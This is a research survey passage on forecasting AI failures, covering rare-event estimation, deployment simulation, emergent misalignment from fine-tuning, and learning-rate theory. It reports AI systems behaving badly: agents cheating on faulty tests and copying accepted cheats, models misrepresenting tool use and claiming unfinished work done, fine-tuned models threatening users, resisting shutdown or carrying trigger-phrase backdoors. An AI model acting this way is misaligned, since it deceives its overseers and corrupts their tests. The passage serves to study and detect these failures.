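In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) at Columbia Business School tried to control these weights while estimating much smaller probabilities. They pointed out that Angell and colleagues had checked their estimates against samples of 10,000 answers, which can't confirm anything rarer than about one in 10,000. Measuring a one-in-a-billion probability to within 10% by ordinary sampling would take about 10¹¹ runs.

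They therefore chose events whose true probability they could calculate another way. Most were the appearance of a particular word within the next 10 to 50 tokens. At every step of an ordinary run, the model gives a probability for that word, even if it outputs a different one. Adding up these probabilities until the word appears, then averaging the sums over many runs, gives a precise estimate even for words that almost never occur.

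The group tested 319 events, some as rare as one in a billion, on models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. For single words with probabilities below one in ten million, 128 answers from the smaller model's substitute put 95% of estimates within a factor of about 15 of the true probability. For words with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in ten million, the method was at least 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the work of preparing the substitute.

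The method did less well when several words had to appear. For three words in any order, it was at best 11 times as efficient overall as ordinary sampling, and for common combinations it was less efficient. These results are a proof of concept for safety. Nobody can calculate the true probability that a model will, for example, delete a customer's database, so nobody can check an estimate of one in a billion for such an event in the same way.

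### Scoring an estimate of one in a million

The Brier score, which weather services use, works badly for probabilities this small. Suppose the true probability is one in a million. An estimate of zero has a squared error of 10⁻¹², while an estimate of one in 100,000 has a squared error about 80 times as large, so the estimate that rules the failure out gets the better score. Scores based on the logarithm of the estimate have the opposite problem. The logarithm of zero is infinite, so a single estimate of zero makes the whole average meaningless.

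Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a penalty that avoids both problems. If the true probability is q and the estimate is p, the penalty is

∫ (t − q) / (t + ε)^α dt, from t = q to t = p

The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero. The constant α sets how the penalty for guessing too low compares with the penalty for guessing too high by the same factor. When α is above about 1.5, underestimates receive the larger penalty. The penalty is lowest when the estimate equals the true probability, so forecasters always do best by giving their honest estimate. A further weighting makes errors by the same factor count about equally for common and rare events.

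Parulekar and Liu compared ways of estimating probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion from the internal numbers of small networks with one, two or four layers. The best method depended on how errors were penalized. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, their own method usually did best. When underestimates were penalized much more, an older method that tends to overestimate did better. A developer who wants to rule out a catastrophe may reasonably prefer the older method, but a team with limited time to investigate alarms may not.

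### Comparing forecasts with what happened

In June 2026 OpenAI published the study of AI failures that comes closest to the way weather services score their forecasts. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) cut off past ChatGPT conversations after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. An automatic grader counted how often these replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as producing forbidden sexual content or lying about the use of a tool. These counts were the forecast. After the model's release, the same grader counted the same misbehavior in real conversations.

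The study covered about 1.3 million conversations and the releases of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Forecasts and outcomes had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 pairs. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), which summarizes the study, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If a failure occurs ten times in 100,000 replies, a forecast with that error would be 15 or about 7.

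The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser to do sums while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, 21 times as high.

Meteorologists also compare a forecast with persistence, the assumption that tomorrow will be like today. Williams and colleagues made the equivalent comparison for GPT-5.4 by assuming that each kind of failure would be as common as it had been with GPT-5.2. Their simulation came closer than persistence to the actual rate for 11 of the 20 kinds of failure, but its average score was no better. Many of the rates had hardly changed, which makes persistence hard to beat. Among the 11 rates that had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer for eight.

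Developers most need to know about changes like these. Over the three releases, there were 13 cases in which the rate of a kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them. OpenAI's usual tests, which use deliberately difficult prompts, were right in seven of the 13.

Two thirds of the 60 forecasts were made in hindsight, for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI registered its forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before release, and replaced them on 20 April after improving the simulation. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April. The team later corrected two mistakes in the figures it was comparing against, and both corrections made its method look worse. That openness makes the result more credible, although OpenAI chose the categories, ran the grader and holds the data.

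According to OpenAI, the simulation can only measure failures that occur at least once in about 200,000 messages. A failure just too rare to measure could still happen nearly 5,000 times a day in a system that gives a billion answers a day. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes the same difficulty in measuring rare failures and proposes a method for estimating them without access to the model's weights. No published study has yet compared an extreme-value forecast of a rare, severe failure with what happened after a model's release.

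### Changes in how people use a model

A measured failure rate can be wrong when real use differs from the test (distribution shift), no matter how many queries the test contained. Jones and colleagues drew their test and deployment queries from the same source, so they did not measure the effect of such a shift.

In OpenAI's study, changes in users' messages added little error to the forecasts. Williams and colleagues measured this by running GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release as well as on older ones. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulation and the real product. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. But GPT-5.4 was a modest step from GPT-5.2, and people used both in similar ways.

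Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested a larger shift by replacing OpenAI's recent data with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were still within a factor of about three on average. But for six kinds of agent-related failure, such as claiming to have finished work that was not done, errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. WildChat is mostly short chats, so it contains little of the long, tool-using work in which those failures occur.

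Failure rates can also drift after release. Williams and colleagues found that the typical failure rate varied more while a single model was on the market than from one model to the next. OpenAI's updates to the system prompt may explain some of this variation, but a developer would still need to keep measuring the rate.

### Attackers who adapt

Attackers make forecasting harder because they adjust their queries based on the model's responses instead of choosing them at random. To measure how much a small change can matter, Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, keeping the meaning and without trying to defeat the safety training. The estimated probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, it rose from about one in a million to 19% with the most harmful of the 25 rewordings.

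The group could still forecast the worst case among rewordings it had not measured. From the risk of a random 30% of all the rewordings, it predicted how likely the other 70% were to contain a query with risk above a given threshold. The predictions were accurate, but rewordings of the same request could appear in both parts, which makes the task easier than predicting the response to new requests.

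An attacker can also post a successful query online, and within a day it may become common even if it was one in a million during testing. Its elicitation probability would be unchanged, but the forecast of how often the behavior occurs would be far too low.

### Agents that copy one another

Agents that work together can change the conditions they are used in. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code always failed. Vaid instructed them not to write code just to pass the tests, and to report any task they could not complete. In the main experiments, which used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, 7% of agents cheated when working alone.

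Vaid then gave agents a shared record of their teammates' code. With the same model and rule, 4% of agents cheated when the record contained only honest work, and 94% cheated when it contained a cheat that the automatic check had accepted. In the terms of Jones and colleagues, the record had become part of the query, so agents in a team were answering different queries from agents working alone.

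This also breaks the assumption that failures are independent. If 16 agents each have a 7% chance of cheating, there is a 69% chance that at least one will. If the check accepts that cheat and the others see it, most of them will probably cheat too. Tests of single agents would then greatly underestimate the team's average rate of cheating, as with separate programs that share a weakness.

Catching cheats only partly stopped them from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater and no labels showing which work had passed. On the first problem, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents slowed the spread. After three rounds, 12% of agents were cheating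 in networks with warnings, compared with 30% in networks without them.

The effect varies by model and task. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than a GPT model did. On a second problem in the same networks, no agent cheated. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so the results don't show how often cheating would start and spread in ordinary work.

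But it has happened without a planted cheat. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents working on mathematical proofs. The platform automatically saved every accepted proof in a shared library, and agents that searched the library for techniques found fraudulent proofs.

Vaid recommends letting agents see other agents' graded work during safety tests. A developer that plans to sell teams of agents would then measure the failure rate of teams, and how much it varies between teams, instead of estimating it by multiplying a single agent's rate.

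## Predicting how fine-tuning will change a model's behavior

A measured failure rate applies to one version of a model, but developers and their customers often train a model further after testing it. Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples can teach it a house style or a programming task. To know whether the earlier safety results still apply, a developer has to predict what else the new examples will change. In 2025, researchers discovered by accident how hard it is to predict these changes.

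### Insecure code and hostile answers

Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes an experiment by Jan Betley of the non-profit Truthful AI and several colleagues, who were studying whether models can describe their own habits. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 requests for code, each followed by an answer with a security flaw that the example didn't point out. As expected, the model learned to write insecure code. But when the researchers asked it to rate its own alignment with human values, it gave itself 40 out of 100, so they began asking it everyday questions. Some of its answers recommended enslaving humans, and one suggested poisoning a husband with antifreeze.

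The group called this emergent misalignment, meaning that training on a narrow task makes a model behave harmfully in unrelated areas. Unlike an emergent capability, it comes from particular training data rather than the model's size.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and about 6% of the time on a larger set of 48 questions fixed in advance. The original GPT-4o almost never did. GPT-3.5 Turbo showed the effect less often, and GPT-4o mini showed it only when asked to answer in code. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), GPT-4o and the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct showed the strongest effect among the models tested.

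The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* describes the control experiments:

- Models trained on secure code gave no misaligned answers.
- Models trained on the same insecure answers also gave none if the user in each example had asked for insecure code for teaching purposes.
- Models trained on only 500 different examples showed little misalignment.
- Models trained to write insecure code only after a trigger phrase were misaligned only when the phrase was present.

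The result of the teaching control is the hardest to predict. The answers were identical in both datasets, so a forecaster who looked only at the answers would have predicted the same result for both. In the trigger experiment, even testing the model would have revealed nothing wrong to a developer who didn't know the trigger phrase.

Before publishing, the group asked AI safety researchers to rate how surprising various results would be. The researchers rated the actual results as highly surprising, especially the praise of Hitler and the hostility to humans. This suggests that specialists had not expected the results, although ratings of surprise are not probabilities and so cannot be scored as forecasts.

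### Testing predictions on new datasets

A later experiment did score predictions. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, built a program to search for ordinary-looking training data that changes a model's behavior. It produced 6,575 datasets of about 150 examples each. Every dataset made a small language model more likely to show one of eight target behaviors, such as resisting shutdown, threatening the user or answering as if it lived in the nineteenth century.

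The group then showed 64 of these datasets to machine-learning researchers and asked them to choose which of the eight behaviors each dataset would cause. The 21 researchers who passed an attention check were right in 63% of 168 attempts. Random guessing would have been right 50% of the time, because many datasets caused several behaviors and any of them counted as a correct answer. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was right 86% of the time.

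Part of GPT-5.6 Sol's lead over the researchers came from predicting that a dataset would make the small model more likely to resist shutdown. This was true of about 67% of the datasets, so giving that answer every time, without reading any data, would have scored slightly higher than the researchers did. But GPT-5.6 Sol did show skill on the harder task of naming the target behavior, where it scored 57%, compared with 21% for the researchers and 12.5% for chance. Ordinary datasets may be easier to predict than these, because the search favored datasets whose effects AI judges had failed to guess.

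Any such prediction can also be only so accurate, because some datasets lost their effect when the group repeated the fine-tuning. Of all the datasets, 72% changed the target behavior in every one of the five other models tested. Among datasets whose effect none of three AI judges had guessed, only 53% did.

### Measuring a trait inside the network

Another approach measures how the model itself represents the training data. As a network processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Chen and colleagues, in work on persona vectors at Anthropic, looked for patterns in these numbers that correspond to character traits. They gave a model opposite instructions, such as to be evil or to be kind, and compared the activations:

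v = average activations under "evil" − average activations under "kind"

The result, v, is the persona vector for that trait. The projection of a text's activations h onto the vector measures how strongly the text expresses the trait:

projection = (h · v) / |v|

Suppose there were only two activations, averaging (5, 2) under "evil" and (1, −1) under "kind". The vector is the difference between these averages, (4, 3), and has length 5. The "evil" average has a projection of (5 × 4 + 2 × 3)/5 = 5.2, and the "kind" average has a projection of 0.2. A training example with activations (3, 1) has a projection of 3.0, slightly more than halfway from "kind" to "evil".

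A developer can calculate this for every example before training. If a dataset scores unusually high, fine-tuning on it will probably strengthen the trait. The method can flag both whole datasets and single examples, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability (the study of the computations inside trained networks). The survey also reports that changes in a model's personality during fine-tuning correlate strongly with movement along the vector. This correlation is evidence that the vector measures the trait, but developers can observe the movement only once training has begun.

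The method assumes that a vector measured before fine-tuning still represents the same trait afterwards. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) offers some support for this. In the open model OLMo-3-7B, vectors taken from early in pretraining could still strengthen the same traits in the finished model.

### Forecasts compared with outcomes

A projection gives a score, but users want to know how often the behavior will occur. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried to forecast that rate. They averaged the activations that a dataset produced in the model before fine-tuning, multiplied the average by a constant, and added the result to the model's activations as it answered test questions. They used these answers as the forecast, then fine-tuned the model and measured the actual rate. The table shows the results for Qwen3-14B.

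| Behavior and training data | Before | Forecast | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the panda as its favorite, after data with a hidden panda bias | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| Names the UK, after data with a hidden UK bias | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Names Ronald Reagan, after data with a hidden Reagan bias | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| Names New York, after data with a hidden New York bias | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |
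| Gives unsafe answers, after insecure code | 40.8% | 44.9% | 45.4% |
| Gives unsafe answers, after secure code | 40.8% | 45.1% | 47.9% |
| Gives unsafe answers, after harmless instructions that mention safety | 40.8% | 47.3% | 41.9% |
| Gives unsafe answers, after harmless instructions that never mention safety | 40.8% | 52.1% | 44.9% |

The forecast predicted the direction correctly in seven of the eight cases, but two of its errors were very large. It was closer to the outcome in five cases, while persistence, the assumption that nothing will change, was closer in three. This modest advantage is uncertain because the group tried a range of constants and reported the best result. A real forecaster would have to choose the constant before knowing the outcome.

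### OpenAI's early warning

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause of emergent misalignment without choosing a trait first. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into a few patterns at a time, called features, from a dictionary of 2.1 million.

1. They ran GPT-4o on the same questions before and after fine-tuning it on bad advice or insecure code, and ranked the features by how much their activity had risen.
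2. They took the top 1,000 and added each one artificially to the original model's activations, a technique called steering, to see which caused misaligned answers. They also checked whether subtracting a feature made the misaligned models behave better.
3. They kept the ten features with the strongest effect and read the texts that activated them most.

The strongest feature responded mainly to quotations from morally dubious characters, so the group named it the "toxic persona" feature. The rise in its activity separated every misaligned model in the comparison from every aligned one.

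The feature also became more active before ordinary tests detected misalignment. The researchers mixed good and bad examples in different proportions. The feature's activity rose substantially when only 5% of the examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misaligned answers appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. In another experiment, the feature was more active in a model trained to cheat on programming problems. That model scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but other tests showed that it had become more deceptive.

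This is useful evidence that a model can change even if it scores zero on a test. But developers can measure the feature only after some fine-tuning, so it detects a change that has already happened inside the model. To forecast with it, they would have to fine-tune on a small share of the data and assume that the rest will change the model in the same way.

### Does the model take on a character?

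Wang and colleagues at OpenAI suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from the text it first trains on, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the characters who would give such answers, along with their other habits. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found features that represent similar characters in four open models and traced them to web pages about villains and domination. Steering a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that a feature linked to the model's usual role as an assistant becomes much weaker in misaligned models. Strengthening it again brought misalignment below 1%.

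Nadaf tested whether the relevant structure exists before fine-tuning. From a 14-billion-parameter model that had not yet been fine-tuned, he extracted a few directions that distinguish a reckless speaker from a cautious one. Blocking these directions throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions made no difference. However, blocking the extracted directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, so it may have prevented the model from learning anything from the bad examples.

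Li, Dai and colleagues argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) that a model carries over what it learned in fine-tuning mainly to questions that resemble the training data, rather than taking on a general evil character. To test this, they used the model's activations before fine-tuning to measure how far each of 822 user questions was from the average training example. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, closer questions tended to receive more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. When they instead told the original models to act evil, the average correlation was close to zero.

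The two accounts lead to different forecasts. If one evil character explains every case, a developer could use a single vector to screen all training data. But when Li and colleagues took the misalignment direction from a model trained on insecure code and removed it from one trained on bad medical advice, the share of misaligned answers rose from 4.5% to 15.3%. Removing the medical model's own direction lowered it to 1.3%. The directions from models trained on medical and financial advice were similar, so a shared vector may work for datasets in the same format.

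As a forecast, the distance measure ranks questions by how badly they will be affected but does not give a rate. The correlation is for averages over groups of up to 20 questions, in the layer of each network where it was strongest. It also did not hold when the researchers added a few random tokens to the end of a question, which changed the answers considerably. A fitted direction predicted these changes better, but fitting it required scores from the fine-tuned model.

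### Results that complicate a forecast

Other researchers reproduced emergent misalignment with many kinds of data. A group at Imperial College London got misaligned answers up to 40% of the time by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or advice on extreme sports, and OpenAI also got them with reinforcement learning. Data without harmful content can have the same effect. In *Position* (2026), which criticizes the evidence in this field, models trained on unusual tastes in art gave misaligned answers 5.9% of the time, about as often as some models trained on insecure code. A filter that removes harmful examples would have let that dataset through.

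The original contrast doesn't always appear either. In Nadaf's own fine-tuning runs, 1.8 to 5.2% of answers were misaligned after training on insecure code, compared with 4.5 to 8.0% after training on the same kind of code presented as teaching material. Nadaf used the first training step to forecast which questions' answers would shift most, and the forecasts correlated with the actual shifts at 0.77 to 0.80. But most of that forecast reflected how easily each question's answers shift under any training, including training on the teaching version.

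Small details of the data can matter a lot. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes misaligned models that seemed to recover after only a few good examples. Much of this recovery came from a difference in answer length, and the models could become misaligned again once the researchers evened out the lengths. OpenAI had also reported quick recovery, after about 120 examples of secure code.

A model's response to fine-tuning can also depend on earlier training whose effects tests don't detect. In *Behavioral Couplings* (2026), researchers trained models in a way that linked two behaviors but left both at or near zero. Later fine-tuning on one behavior increased both, whereas the same fine-tuning without the earlier training increased only the targeted behavior. Two models with the same test scores could therefore respond differently to the same data, so a forecast based only on the data and test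 scores would be wrong for one of them.

### How close this is to weather forecasting

These methods are a first step toward forecasting the effects of fine-tuning the way we forecast weather. They use a partly understood model of what happens and measurements from the network in question, and researchers have compared some predictions with outcomes. But most of the methods produce a score or a ranking rather than a probability, and nobody has built up a record of forecasts made in advance. Barez and colleagues conclude that nearly all the evidence for early warning from measurements inside networks is retrospective. The datasets from Ye and colleagues could help, because they let anyone make and score predictions for thousands of cases.

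So far the evidence covers traits that someone has named, such as malice, flattery or a fondness for pandas. Most of it comes from GPT-4o and open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and involves predicting the effects of one short round of fine-tuning. Companies train their products for much longer, on mixtures of many datasets. Forecasting a short round also saves little time. The method in *From Data to Behavior* took about seven and a half minutes on Qwen3-14B, while fine-tuning and testing the model took 28 to 42 minutes. A developer who has the time and computing power for a trial run should do one, and use forecasts to decide which datasets to examine first and which behaviors to test.

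Choosing the behaviors to test is harder. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that a low overall rate of misalignment can hide large changes in particular behaviors, so developers need a separate test for each. Persona vectors can't identify which behaviors to test, since someone has to describe a trait before measuring it. OpenAI's features partly avoid this problem. When the researchers ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, without testing for misalignment, the toxic persona and three sarcastic ones were among the top 100. Someone would still have to recognize which of the 100 were dangerous, and the researchers already knew what they were looking for.

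Language models can also suggest what to test. Ye and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 to name four possible side effects of each dataset, without giving it a list to choose from. For 19% of the datasets, none of the four matched the target behavior. Companies also have trouble predicting side effects in their own products. A dataset that Anthropic used to teach Claude Opus 4.7 business skills also made the model more dishonest. The company traced this to the dataset only after releasing the model, and used what it learned to improve the training of Opus 4.8.

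## Calculating training settings from theory

Most of the predictions so far come from fitting measurements of earlier models. For a few training settings, researchers can instead calculate a good value from how a network works, much as an engineer calculates how far a beam will sag. The clearest case is the learning rate, which developers can't afford to tune directly on their largest models.

### Why wider networks need a lower learning rate

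A layer's width, n, is the number of neurons, or weighted sums, that it computes. Each neuron in a hidden layer (one between the input and the output) adds up n products of a weight and an input. Before training, the weights are random, so positive and negative products mostly cancel and the total grows only as √n. With 10,000 products of size 1, the total is typically about 100.

The changes that training makes to the weights add up instead of cancelling. To raise a neuron's total, the training program raises the weights on positive inputs and lowers the weights on negative ones. When a similar input arrives later, all these changes push the total in the same direction, so 10,000 of them have 10,000 times the effect of one.

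Adam, an optimizer that developers often use for language models, rescales the changes so that each weight moves by roughly the learning rate. One step therefore changes a neuron's total by roughly

n × learning rate × typical size of an input

To keep this change the same at every width, the learning rate must fall as 1/n. Suppose a network of width 256 trains best at a rate of 0.008. A network of width 8,192 is 32 times as wide, so its hidden layers need a rate of 0.008/32 = 0.00025. At 0.008, each step would change the totals 32 times as much as in the smaller network.

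Maximal update parametrization (μP or muP) is a set of such rules for the whole network. They let every layer change as much as possible at each step without the effect of those changes growing with width.

| Setting | Width 256 | Width 8,192 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate of hidden layers | 0.008 | 0.00025 |
| Learning rate of the embedding | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| Typical starting weight in hidden layers (1/√n) | 0.063 | 0.011 |
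| Typical starting weight in the output layer (1/n) | 0.0039 | 0.00012 |

The embedding's learning rate stays the same because the network looks up each token's numbers in a table instead of adding up n products. If developers use one rate for all layers, they have to choose between hidden layers that change too fast and an embedding that hardly learns.

### From a test on GPT-3 to current practice

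Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Tensor Programs V*, tested these rules on a model the size of the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3. They searched for good settings on a model with about 40 million parameters and a width of 256, then used them to train the full-size model, which had a width of 4,096. The search took 7% as much computation as training the large model. The large model did better than OpenAI's published model of the same size on most tests and was comparable to the 13-billion-parameter version.

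The group also retrained the original model with its old settings. The new model's loss was 1.98, compared with 2.03 for the retrained one, but μP may not explain the whole gap because the models differed in two other ways. The group had mistakenly given the retrained model a different way of representing the positions of words. It had also stored the new model's numbers more precisely, because training at lower precision had often failed.

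The group also used the rules in reverse, to debug a large network with a small one. When some settings made a network of width 8,192 fail partway through training, the group transferred them to a network of width 256. The small network failed too, and the group found the cause much faster than it could have in the large one.

Many developers of openly documented language models have since used versions of μP, according to *Weight Decay may matter more than μP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025). Meta used an internal technique called MetaP for Llama 4, and configuration files suggest that xAI used μP for Grok-2. OpenAI, whose staff helped write *Tensor Programs V*, cited the paper in the GPT-4 report but kept the training details secret.

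### The rule works better than its derivation

Lingle (2024) tested models with up to 10 billion parameters in *An Empirical Study of μP Learning Rate Transfer*. In most settings, the best learning rate for a small model was also the best for much larger ones. This failed in some settings, for example when the layers that rescale the network's internal numbers had trainable weights. In the main comparisons, Lingle tried rates a factor of four apart, so the test could have missed a shift in the best rate of less than about a factor of two.

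*u-μP* (2024) attributes some of the early success to unusual test conditions. Yang, Hu and colleagues had trained small models on the same text many times, at a constant learning rate. In a more typical setup, the best learning rate changed with the model's width. It stopped changing with width when researchers removed the trainable weights from the rescaling layers and changed the weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step.

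Kosson and colleagues explain why weight decay matters so much. They found that μP's assumption about how updates align with their inputs holds only briefly, at the start of training. After that, the weights of a wide network should change by the same percentage per step as those of a narrow one, but μP prescribes a smaller percentage. The version of weight decay that works best cancels this reduction later in training. They were able to largely replace μP by raising the learning rate more slowly at the start.

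*Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (Kalra and Barkeshli, 2026) compares μP with a simpler recipe that lowers every layer's learning rate as 1/n. The two recipes differ in four ways, and tests of all 16 combinations showed that nearly all of μP's advantage came from keeping the embedding layer's learning rate high. The paper also found that under μP, errors in the transferred rate should matter less as networks get wider.

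An engineer can check the beam formula's assumptions before using it. The derivation of μP assumes a network whose width far exceeds its number of training steps, a fixed amount of data and full alignment, and Kalra and Barkeshli point out that none of these holds in practice. The rule still works well, but researchers had to find its limits and some of its corrections by experiment. According to *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026), the first formal proof that the best learning rate transfers across widths covers only networks without the nonlinear step. Large models usually train for longer than small ones, which *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (2026) describes as a major challenge for transfer. New network designs can also need new derivations. Chickering, Wang and colleagues worked out the rules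 for one widely used component only in 2026, in *GQA-μP*.

### The edge of stability

Theory also gives an upper limit for the learning rate. Imagine the loss as a valley with height sx²/2, where x is the distance from the lowest point and s is the sharpness, or how strongly the valley curves. The slope at x is sx. Plain gradient descent moves downhill by the slope times the learning rate η, so the new position is

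x − ηsx = (1 − ηs)x

If η is 0.5 and s is 3, each step multiplies x by −0.5. The position jumps to the other side of the valley but ends up half as far from the bottom. If s is 5 instead, each step multiplies x by −1.5, so a distance of 10 becomes 15 and then 22.5. Training is unstable whenever s is greater than 2/η, which is 4 in this example.

A network's sharpness is the largest curvature of its loss in any direction. Cohen and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, measured it while training networks on the full dataset at every step. At each learning rate η they show, the sharpness rose to 2/η and then stayed at or just above that value. The loss fluctuated from step to step but kept falling in the long run. In an example from *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026), the sharpness of a small image-recognition network trained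 at a learning rate of 0.5 levelled off near 4.

The valley calculation therefore gives the right value for the limit but wrongly predicts that training will blow up past it. In a real network, the curvature varies from place to place. As the weights swing back and forth across a steep valley, they drift towards a flatter part of it, which lowers the sharpness. Simon and colleagues report that calculations including this effect closely match the path the weights take in experiments. But nobody has a quantitative explanation of why sharpness rises in realistic networks.

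Developers can't use the formula to calculate the best learning rate. As *Understanding Gradient Descent on Edge of Stability in Deep Learning* (2022) points out, they usually don't know the sharpness and set the rate by trial and error. The formula also applies only to plain gradient descent on the full dataset. Language models train on small batches with optimizers like Adam, and researchers are still extending the theory to those conditions.

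### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues see such results as the beginning of a scientific theory, which they call learning mechanics. They offer five lines of evidence:

- Researchers can solve some simplified networks exactly. In networks without the nonlinear step, they can calculate the order in which training picks up patterns in the data, starting with the strongest.
- Very large networks can be easier to describe than small ones. The theory behind μP came from studying networks of infinite width.
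- Some measurements of whole networks follow simple laws, including scaling laws and the edge of stability.
- Researchers can separate the effects of some hyperparameters from the rest of training, as μP does with width and learning rate.
- Different networks often end up alike. Image generators with different designs can turn the same random noise into nearly identical pictures.

The theory is meant to predict averages and other coarse quantities accurately, without guaranteeing anything about the worst case. Simon and colleagues compare this to the flow of a fluid through a pipe. Calculating the path of a turbulent fluid is extremely hard, but engineers can predict whether the flow will be turbulent from a single number, which depends on the pipe's diameter and the fluid's speed, density and viscosity. They see learning mechanics as the physics of neural networks, mechanistic interpretability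 as the biology, and the study of a model's abilities, personality and goals as the psychology.

### Deriving a scaling exponent from text

Researchers still can't predict the exponents in scaling laws in general, but in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) derived one of them for two small collections of text. This exponent describes how fast loss falls with more training text when model size is not the limit.

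1. Tokens that are far apart in a text are less closely related. The correlation between tokens n places apart falls as n^(−β), where β is a property of the text.
2. A model can learn a correlation only if it stands out from coincidences in the training text. With P tokens of text, coincidences have a strength of about 1/√P, so the model can use correlations up to a distance of about P^(1/(2β)).
3. A perfect predictor that sees the previous n tokens has a loss somewhat above the lowest possible value. This excess falls as n^(−γ), where γ is another property of the text.
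4. Replacing n in step 3 with the distance from step 2 shows that the model's excess loss falls as P^(−γ/(2β)).

In TinyStories, a collection of short AI-written stories, γ is 0.325 and β is 0.88, so the exponent is 0.325/1.76 = 0.185. Training on ten times as much text should therefore remove about 35% of the excess loss. For a collection of Wikipedia articles, the exponent is 0.141 and the predicted reduction is about 28%. When the group trained models on these texts, the losses fell at rates consistent with the predictions over most of the range tested.

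This is stronger evidence than a good fit, because the group did not adjust any constants to match the loss curves. But the group had to train language models on the same text to measure γ, so a developer could not yet make this prediction from the text alone. The theory also gives only the exponent, not the loss itself. It assumes that a network quickly learns to use every correlation within reach, an assumption the group expects to fail for shallow networks. The tests involved correlations over a few tens of tokens, while the largest models train on trillions of tokens and can read more than 100,000 at once.

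The derivation can also suggest where a trend will bend. In the Wikipedia articles, correlations follow a different power law beyond about 32 tokens. By the same argument, the exponent should change once a model has enough text to learn these longer-range correlations.

### Is a theory of large networks possible?

*Quick Paper Review*, a LessWrong response to Simon and colleagues, disputes both their case that some theory will emerge and their case that it will be useful, though it finds the first more convincing. So far, researchers have mostly used learning mechanics to explain results they already knew. Engineers told the reviewer that such theories had not helped them with large language models. The reviewer treats μP as the main exception, but adds that people could have found its rules by experiment or with a very simple model.

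One commenter replied that if sophisticated theories of learning can't explain the leading models, the missing complexity is probably in the data. The reviewer saw no reason to expect a theory of data to do better. Simon and colleagues think the field needs theories of both learning and data, and Cagnetta and colleagues' derivation is a small example of combining them.

The reviewer also objects that learning mechanics describes training in general and doesn't try to identify what a particular network has learned. Someone checking a model for hidden dangerous behavior could not rely on it. Simon and colleagues agree that their theory is too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own, and they expect interpretability researchers to address those questions.

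Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, argues that no usable theory of a large network's outputs is possible. Engineers can rely on a tested device because the tests support a simple theory that also covers untested cases. Worden imagines a calculator that multiplies by looking up answers in a huge table of unknown origin. Even if it passes 120 tests, any untested entry could still be wrong. In Worden's view a neural network is similar, because a full theory of it would be a list of billions of weights, and getting a prediction from that list would require running the network.

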